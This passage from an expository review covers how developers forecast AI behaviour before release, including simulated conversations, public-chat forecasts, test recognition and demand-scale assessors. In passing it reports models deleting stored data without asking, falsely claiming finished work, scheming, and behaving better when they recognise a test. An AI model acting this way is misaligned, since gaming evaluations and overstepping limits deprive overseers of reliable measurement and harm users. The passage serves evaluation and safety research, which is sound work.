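A developer can also cancel out some of the environment's error by simulating both the old model and the new one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, compares simulations of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 on the same conversations. The ratio between the two simulated rates gives the predicted change. This method would have improved the forecast for harassment by GPT-5.4 from 36.5 to about 54, closer to the actual rate of 63.4. The simulated rates were 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, both much too low, but their ratio implies a 3% fall from GPT-5.2's actual rate of 56.0. Across the nine disallowed-content categories with simulated rates for both models, the adjustment reduces the median error for GPT-5.4 from a factor of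 about 1.5 to 1.25, compared with 1.4 for a forecast of no change. Nine categories are too few to show that the method would generally work this well.

OpenAI also published forecasts for GPT-5.5, but then changed the simulation too much to compare them fairly with the real rates. For GPT-5.6, it reports a median error of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for other misbehaviour. These figures come from simulating GPT-5.5 on that model's own conversations, so they measure only the environment's error, not the accuracy of a forecast for a new model.

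### Simulated tools for coding agents

The environment is hardest to reproduce for agents, whose work can involve hundreds of actions on files, websites and other software. The original files may have changed since the conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

OpenAI's solution is to have another language model invent the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff. They gave the simulating model the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to some network services. To measure realism, they showed a language model a real and a simulated version of the same task and asked which was real. This judge mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time without these aids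 and 49.5% with them, where 50% would be no better than guessing. A person or a stronger model might still notice differences.

The method has had one apparent success with agents. Before GPT-5.6's release, a simulation of OpenAI's internal coding work predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting stored data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI reports that it saw increases of similar size when it monitored real internal use. However, some of the replayed conversations came from an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI was already using internally, so this was an easier test than forecasting from the old model's conversations alone.

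### Forecasts from public conversations

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested whether outsiders, who don't have OpenAI's private conversations, could use the public collection WildChat instead. WildChat contains a million conversations from volunteers who got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024 in return for sharing their chats. Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.4, write new final replies in about 100,000 of these conversations. They then compared the rates of 19 kinds of misbehaviour in the new replies with the rates in real use.

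The average error was about threefold, and 95% of the estimates were within a factor of 11. That is fairly good for estimates based on conversations two to three years out of date, given that the rates ranged over four orders of magnitude. Estimates this accurate can distinguish common misbehaviour from rare, but often can't show which model is better. In the main study, Williams and colleagues used WildChat to predict which of two models would have the lower rate, and were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

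For six categories connected with tools and longer tasks, such as false claims about tools or finished work, errors in the estimates were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. This can't be the same kind of average as the threefold figure, since six such categories out of 19 would push an ordinary average well above three. A few extreme cases probably account for much of the 37-fold figure. The estimates were probably worse in these categories because WildChat has few conversations of the relevant kind. About two thirds of the sample had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Better estimates would need newer public conversations in which models use tools.

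Outsiders also can't usually read a model's full written reasoning, which the grader uses to judge whether a false statement was deliberate. Without that reasoning, the average error for categories such as deception rose only from 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for hiding uncertainty roughly tripled.

### Models that recognise a test

A language model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model gives harmful help in 1% of real cases, but recognises 90% of tests and gives no harmful help in those. The measured rate will be 0.1 × 1% = 0.1%, a tenth of the real rate. In the formula, the values of E[R] then differ between the test and real use, even if the requests are the same.

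Williams and colleagues measured recognition in three ways with GPT-5.2. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation was a test, and searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in a safety test and for any reasoning about how someone would grade or monitor it. The table includes Williams and colleagues' results for a set of tests of scheming, meaning covert pursuit of goals that the developer didn't intend:

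| | Real use | Simulated use | Scheming tests | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy called it a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Model wrote that it was in a safety test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.80% | 0% |
| Model wrote about grading or monitoring | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.87% | 29.06% |

The separate copy relied mainly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called `solution.py`. Replayed real conversations rarely contain these clues, so the model is more likely to have behaved normally in the simulation. This is not proof, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

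Newer models make behaviour after release harder to forecast because they recognise tests more often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks in which Astra's reasoning showed signs of recognising a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When several models did the original work, the rate was 0.76%. In the simulation, Astra was also flagged for fewer serious violations than Sol, 34 against 73. If Astra behaved better because it suspected a test, a forecast that it will improve on Sol after release would be too optimistic.

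OpenAI checked this by removing every task in which either model showed signs of recognition. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. OpenAI also found almost identical rates of reasoning about grading or monitoring in real and simulated work. These checks make it less likely that recognition explains the whole improvement, but they can't detect suspicions that Astra didn't write down. The same system card reports that Astra's written reasoning was less informative about its misbehaviour than Sol's.

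Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, found signs that Astra recognised the test in 41.1% of runs at high reasoning effort and 50.6% at maximum effort. It concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in those runs were not substantial evidence about the model either way. Apollo had built its test scenarios to provoke deception, so these rates don't apply to replayed conversations.

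### How rare a failure can a test detect?

Even a perfectly realistic test has trouble with rare failures. If a failure occurs at rate x and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − x)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − x)ⁿ = 0.05, so x ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

If the support company tests 500 requests and finds no dangerous advice, the true rate could still be as high as 3/500, or 0.6%. At 100,000 requests a month, that would mean up to 600 dangerous replies. The corresponding limit for the 100,000 WildChat conversations is 0.003%. Neither Astra nor Sol received a highest-severity flag in the 54,218 coding tasks, so the true rate of such flags could be as high as about one in 18,000.

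A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. OpenAI would need about 30 million conversations without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than one in ten million. OpenAI says that in its experiments the method can't measure behaviour that occurs less often than once in 200,000 messages.

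The limit also assumes that the grader detects every failure. If it detects only a share s, the limit rises to about 3 / (n · s). OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a test of the monitor that rates coding agents' misbehaviour. The researchers removed a known category from the monitor's instructions to imitate an unfamiliar kind of failure. The monitor then gave fewer than half of the serious cases their proper rating. With s below one half, the limit is more than 6/n.

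New kinds of misbehaviour are harder to find than known ones, because somebody has to recognise the pattern first. Williams and colleagues assumed that their search would find any new kind that appeared at least ten times. They found none for GPT-5.4. If the assumption holds and there are at most ten new kinds, their sample of about 700,000 real conversations is large enough to rule out new misbehaviour that occurs more than about once in 35,000 replies. The main evidence for the assumption is that the same search, applied to a simulation of GPT-5.1, would have found calculator hacking before release. But calculator hacking was relatively common in that model, so finding it is weak evidence that the search would find something ten times as rare.

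Testers can look for rare failures more efficiently by choosing conversations where such failures are more likely, then using importance weights to correct the estimated rate. Williams and colleagues suggest this for future versions. This method can't help with failures that depend on a new ability or tool absent from the old conversations. For those, developers still need people and programs that deliberately try to make the model fail. Such tests can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it will happen.

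## Can success be predicted from what a task demands?

A company deciding whether its assistant should handle a request that has just arrived needs a forecast for that particular request, based on something about the request itself. Even an accurate forecast of how the system will do across a million conversations is little help with that decision.

### What an average leaves out

A common way to score such forecasts is the squared error, the squared gap between the forecast and the result (1 for a resolved request, 0 for an unresolved one). If the support company forecasts 80% for every request, its mean squared error on the old mix is

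0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.032 + 0.128 = 0.16

If it sorts the requests first and forecasts 95%, 70% or 20% according to their kind, the error falls to 0.1075, which is the within-question variance from the calculation of sampling error. The saving of 0.0525 is the between-question variance, and it grows when the mix changes:

| Forecast for each request | Error on the old mix (60/30/10) | Error on the new mix (20/30/50) |
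|---|---|---|
| 80% every time | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| The true average of the mix | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| The success rate for its kind | 0.1075 | 0.1525 |

The forecasts by kind need no correction after the change. Their error rises only because more of the requests now have uncertain results. The company could also act on these forecasts. For example, if it passed every hard request in the new mix straight to staff, the assistant would resolve 40 of the remaining 50, a success rate of 80% instead of 50%.

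*Not a Number*, by Burnell, Burden and colleagues, describes two hypothetical self-driving cars that complete a similar share of their trips safely. The first drives almost perfectly in good visibility but struggles on winding roads in heavy fog. The second copes with most weather but occasionally crashes for no apparent reason. An operator could keep the first car off the road on foggy days, but has no comparable rule for the second.

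They found a similar pair, Juohmaru and Sparklemotion, among 68 AI agents that had entered the Animal-AI Olympics, a 2019 competition with tasks from research on animal cognition. The two had similar success rates on 99 simple tasks in which the agent had to reach a reward in a simulated arena. Juohmaru did well when the reward was large and close, while Sparklemotion's successes showed no clear relation to its size or distance.

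Burnell and colleagues then used part of the results to predict the rest. Predictions from each agent's average were wrong 33.6% of the time. Adding the reward's size, its distance and whether it was in front of the agent cut this to 20.6%. This comparison probably overstates the benefit of the extra information, because the predictions from averages seem to have been random guesses weighted by each agent's success rate. The mean squared error, which doesn't have this problem, fell by a smaller proportion, from 0.176 to 0.154.

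### Item response theory

*Capability-oriented evaluation* estimates a system's abilities and a task's demands separately, then predicts the result from the two. Its oldest tool is *item response theory*, which psychologists developed for exams. In a common version, the chance of success is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(a − d)))

where a is the system's ability, d is the question's difficulty and s controls how sharply success falls as questions get harder. The mixed model that NIST tested uses the same equation with s = 1. For a system with an ability of 3:

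| Difficulty | Chance of success, s = 1 | Chance of success, s = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 98% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 12% | 2% |

Testers record which systems answered which questions correctly, and a program finds the system abilities and question difficulties that best fit those results. A new question has no difficulty estimate until some systems have answered it, which is a problem for forecasting. An extension called the linear logistic test model avoids this problem by calculating difficulty from features of the question, such as the number of steps it requires.

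Both versions give each system a single ability, which is often not enough. The rival assistant from the earlier example is worse than the company's own at simple requests but better at hard ones. The formula can't produce that pattern, because it gives the system with more ability a better chance on every question, whatever the values of d and s.

A *measurement layout* rates the system on several abilities and rates each task on how much it demands of each ability. Suppose a request has a demand of 2 on knowledge of company policy and 4 on arithmetic, and the assistant's abilities are 4 and 3. With s = 1, its chances of meeting the two demands are 88% and 27%. If the request requires both and the chances are independent, the forecast is 0.88 × 0.27 = 24%. Averaging the abilities and the demands first would give 62%, because the assistant's surplus in policy knowledge would offset its shortfall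 in arithmetic. The layout needs a different formula for tasks where one strength can make up for another weakness, such as recognising a person by either face or voice.

The designers of a layout choose the formula and annotate the demands of each task. They estimate the system's abilities by Bayesian inference, which starts with a range of plausible values and narrows it as results come in. The forecast for a new task averages over the values that are still plausible, so it reflects the testers' remaining uncertainty. The main obstacle is the expert work needed to design each layout and annotate every task.

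### Eighteen scales of demand

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (preprint March 2025, published in *Nature* in 2026) uses a language model for the annotation. The researchers wrote 18 rubrics, each describing one kind of demand on a scale from 0 to "5 or more". Eleven cover mental abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and recognising the limits of one's own knowledge, and five cover areas of knowledge, such as the natural sciences.

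The remaining two are *atypicality*, how unlikely it is that the question has appeared elsewhere, and *volume*, which rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person would need. Atypicality helps to account for answers that a model has memorised. Volume separates long tasks from those that need more advanced skills. Ten easy additions give more chances to make a mistake than one, but they don't require more advanced arithmetic. A 19th figure, *unguessability*, is the chance that a guess will be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

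As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10 could answer a question at level 2, one in 100 at level 3 and one in 1,000 at level 4. The researchers used this rule for every scale so that level 4 in logic would be roughly as demanding as level 4 in chemistry. A question can have very different levels on different scales. For example, a classic puzzle about where a girl will look for a marble that somebody moved while she was away may be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

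The 16,108 questions came from 63 tasks in 20 existing benchmarks. GPT-4o rated each question on 18 rubrics, one at a time, reasoning step by step before choosing a level. This produced 289,944 annotations. Each rubric included three sample questions for every level, which helped the model apply it consistently.

Five of the researchers annotated 900 of the same questions, with three people annotating each one, and discussed any large disagreements. Before the discussion, their agreement with one another averaged 0.83 on an index where 0.7 is the usual threshold for good agreement. GPT-4o's agreement with the levels they settled on averaged 0.86. Because the annotators had worked on the project, the check doesn't show how well outsiders would agree.

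### From results to a capability profile

To measure one ability, the researchers select questions that demand it at least as much as any other ability. For knowledge of the natural sciences at level 3, for example, they keep questions rated 3 on that scale and no higher on any other. They calculate the system's success rate at each level and fit a falling curve like the one in item response theory. The ability is the area under the curve, which is roughly the level at which the system succeeds half the time. Repeating this for all 18 scales gives the *capability profile*.

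Llama-3.1-405B, an open model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 in natural-science knowledge. It correctly answered 62% of the 3,785 questions used to calculate that figure. If testers added 500 copies of each of the 699 questions at level 5, its average score would fall below 40%, but its success rate at each level and its ability would stay the same.

The profiles of the strongest models are less certain because some of their abilities are above 5, the top of the scale. Those values depend on extending the curve beyond the data and assuming that success falls to zero at level 20. Small differences between these models therefore deserve little weight.

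Across the 15 models, knowledge depended mostly on model size. As expected, models trained to reason at length did better on logic and mathematics. They also did better at identifying relevant information and understanding other minds, though the last finding is tentative because it rests on only about 300 questions.

### Predicting individual answers

An *assessor* is a separate model that predicts whether a system will succeed on a task before the system attempts it. The researchers trained one for each of the 15 language models. Each assessor was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. It learned from the 19 figures for each question and whether the language model had answered correctly. Training took about four seconds on a laptop processor.

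They tested the assessors on familiar tasks by holding back a tenth of the questions at a time, on new tasks by holding back whole tasks, and on new benchmarks by holding back whole benchmarks. They also built two kinds of assessor that worked from the question's text. One used word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words), and the other was a small Llama model fine-tuned on the questions.

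The table gives the AUC, here the chance that an assessor's prediction of success is higher for a question the model gets right than for one it gets wrong. The calibration error, in percentage points, is in brackets. To calculate it, the researchers sorted the predictions into ten bands and averaged the gaps between the average prediction and the actual success rate in each, weighting each band by its number of questions. The last row, from the supplement to *General Scales*, uses only GPT-4o's rating of each question's overall difficulty from 1 to 5.

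| What the assessor used | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 demand figures | 0.839 (1.1) | 0.810 (2.2) | 0.747 (3.7) |
| Word embeddings | 0.805 (3.2) | 0.740 (4.7) | 0.480 (11.4) |
| Full text, fine-tuned Llama | 0.840 (4.3) | 0.788 (7.5) | 0.692 (12.1) |
| One difficulty rating | 0.729 (0.1) | 0.704 (4.3) | 0.699 (9.0) |

(All figures are averages that give more weight to the more accurate language models. The supplement's captions appear to swap new tasks and new benchmarks for the last row, and the table corrects this.)

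Using a system's average score as the forecast for every question gives an AUC of 0.5, because it can't rank one question above another. On familiar tasks, the fine-tuned model ranked questions as well as the demand figures did, but its probabilities were less accurate. On new benchmarks, the demand figures gave clearly better rankings and probabilities. The text-based assessors had probably learned which topics and phrasings were associated with success, and those associations didn't hold on the new benchmarks.

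The results also varied by language model. For GPT-4o, the AUC fell only from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks. For OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15, it fell from 0.85 to 0.71. The forecasts were therefore weaker for the reasoning models, which are closer to the systems people use now.

A summary for Microsoft by the ADeLe (*AI evaluation with Demand Levels*) Team reports "approximately 88% accuracy" in predicting how GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B perform on new tasks. This figure appears to be GPT-4o's AUC of 0.882 on familiar tasks, which doesn't mean that 88% of the predictions were right. The AUC on new benchmarks was lower.

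### How much do the scales contribute?

On new benchmarks, the single difficulty rating reached an AUC of 0.70, not far below the 0.75 from all 19 figures. Using all 19 improved calibration much more, cutting the error from 9.0 points to 3.7. The single rating might therefore be enough for a company that only wants to send the riskiest requests to staff, but the 19 figures are more useful to a company that needs to know whether the chance of success is 60% or 90%.

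The researchers also tried smaller sets of inputs. Atypicality, volume and unguessability, which are not mental abilities, gave an AUC of 0.74 on familiar tasks and 0.64 on new benchmarks. Much of the predictability of benchmark questions therefore comes from how unusual, long or guessable they are. Six well-chosen inputs gave an AUC of 0.742 on new benchmarks, nearly as good as all 19. But the most useful six differed between families of models, so dropping the other 13 could be a mistake for a new model.

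The assessors don't use the capability profile. They learn directly from the demands and the results. To test the profile itself, the researchers combined abilities and demands in a formula that needs no training:

S = [(1/19) × (Σ σ(aᵢ − dᵢ)^r + u^r)]^(1/r)

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), aᵢ and dᵢ are the ability and the demand on scale i, the sum runs over the 18 scales, and u is the chance of guessing correctly. The number r sets how much one serious shortfall lowers the forecast. When r is 1, the formula is an ordinary average, and lower values give more weight to shortfalls.

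The best ranking came with r = 0.25, which gave an AUC of 0.757 but a calibration error of 10.6 points. The profile is therefore a reasonable guide to which questions a model is more likely to get wrong, but the probabilities it gives are poorly calibrated. The ADeLe Team attributes its accurate forecasts to matching a model's capability profile with a task's demands, but the most accurate ones came from the trained assessors.

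### Is a language model a reliable annotator?

A language model may misjudge what a question requires, especially if the question is beyond its ability. For example, GPT-4o gave one question about the results of fertilisation a 4 for knowledge of applied sciences, while the human annotators had agreed on 0.

The researchers mainly reply that the method works with other annotators. DeepSeek-V3 had an average agreement of 0.83 with the human levels, and its annotations predicted success almost as well, with an AUC of 0.739 on new benchmarks. A much smaller Llama model, with 8 billion parameters, had an agreement of 0.74 and an AUC of 0.714. GPT-4o's levels also changed little when the researchers shuffled the answer options in 200 questions.

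GPT-4o was both the annotator and the most predictable of the 15 models, possibly because it gave high levels to questions that happened to be difficult for it. But it was still the most predictable model when DeepSeek-V3 did the annotating, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The selection of questions may also have made the predictions more accurate. At the last stage, the researchers discarded about 12% of the questions because two AI graders did not clearly agree on whether GPT-4o's answer was right, which removed the questions with the least certain results. Together with earlier checks for wrong or ambiguous questions, this removed over a quarter of the original 21,996. That makes sense for studying abilities, but a support company can't discard ambiguous requests, so its forecasts would probably be less accurate.

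### Newer models, longer tasks and other set-ups

None of the 15 models is newer than early 2025, and the ADeLe Team acknowledges that much stronger models and agents have appeared since it developed the first version. A model that answers nearly everything correctly leaves an assessor with few failures to learn from, and few of the questions are at level 5. The team proposes adding harder questions and a second set of rubrics, from 5 to "10 or more", for anything that reaches the top of the present scales. Old annotations would remain valid, but it is not yet known whether the forecasts would stay accurate at those levels.

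The evidence on long tasks with tools is weaker still. All the questions ask for a text answer that an AI grader can check, so the benchmarks offer little evidence on dynamic interaction, a limitation noted in the preprint. The ADeLe Team notes that volume resembles METR's time horizon, since both concern how long a task would take a person, and argues that a single dimension of this kind predicts less than many dimensions together. That seems plausible, but the study didn't test it on agents. An agent's task can also become harder partway through. If a software package fails to install, an easy job may require a different method, and nobody can annotate that demand in advance.

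A profile, like an average score, also depends on the set-up used for testing. The researchers ran o1 at its low setting for reasoning effort and limited the ordinary models to 2,000 tokens per answer. A higher effort setting or token limit could have given the same models different profiles. *General Scales* calls ability a property of the system that doesn't depend on the distribution of tasks. At best, this means a profile still applies when the mix of questions changes, not when the tools or limits do.

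The profile is only partly protected even against a new mix of questions. According to the supplement, it depends on which demands tend to occur together because of how the researchers select questions for each curve. A user with a different set-up can retest the system and train a new assessor. A reduced set of 6,179 questions gave nearly the same profiles with less testing.

### Forecasts from other scores and other people

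It takes less work to forecast a system's score on one benchmark from its scores on others, but the forecast can be far off even when the benchmarks look alike. OlymMATH, a set of competition problems, has an easy part and a hard part. A reasoning model with 14 billion parameters, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, scored 61.8% on the easy part and 13.3% on the hard part, so using the first score as the forecast for the second would have given an error of 48.5 points. The annotations help explain the drop. The reasoning demands were mostly around level 3 in the easy part and level 4 in the hard part, close to the level at which this model's success falls fastest.

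Researchers can reduce such errors by looking for patterns across many models and benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index, for instance, applies item response theory to published benchmark scores to place every model on one scale. It needs no new annotations, but its single number can hide large differences, such as the gap between Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch's own work.

The ADeLe Team objects that scales built from a population of models change whenever the population changes. If every model of a generation has some ability, an analysis of the differences between those models won't find it. The team points to three studies that looked for the basic abilities behind language models' scores and found three, one and two, respectively. It attributes these different results to the changing selection of models and a narrow choice of benchmarks.

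Fixed scales avoid that problem, but somebody has to choose them. The team's own tests suggest that the initial choice matters quite a lot, although the team now says it matters little as long as researchers check which dimensions predict success. In those tests, an assessor that used Bloom's taxonomy, a well-known classification of learning goals, reached an AUC of 0.66 on familiar tasks, below the 0.73 from a single difficulty rating.

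An assessor can also forecast a system's score on a whole benchmark before anyone runs the system on it. A language model annotates the questions, and the forecast is the average of the predicted probabilities of success. The error in that average can't be larger than the calibration error on the same set of questions. The calibration error of 3.7 points on new benchmarks is therefore encouraging, but the error on a single benchmark could be larger, because an overestimate on one can cancel an underestimate on another. Pham and colleagues' MetaEvaluator was also off by an average of 3.7 points, though on a much narrower kind of task.

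People's predictions are a weak alternative. The supplement to *General Scales* cites a study in which people did only slightly better than chance at predicting which problems GPT-4 would solve. In another study, people who had seen some of a model's answers tended to overestimate its performance on other questions, particularly when the model was large and the stakes were high.

The support company could build a small assessor. Its features might include whether a request involves a calculation, how many policies apply and whether the customer has left out a necessary detail. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten failures per feature, and the company's 500 test requests contain only about 100 failures, so the assessor should use no more than ten features. The company should then test it on requests it wasn't trained on. Sorting requests into simple, medium and hard already gives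 a mean squared error of 0.1075 on the old mix, so the assessor is worth keeping only if its error is lower.
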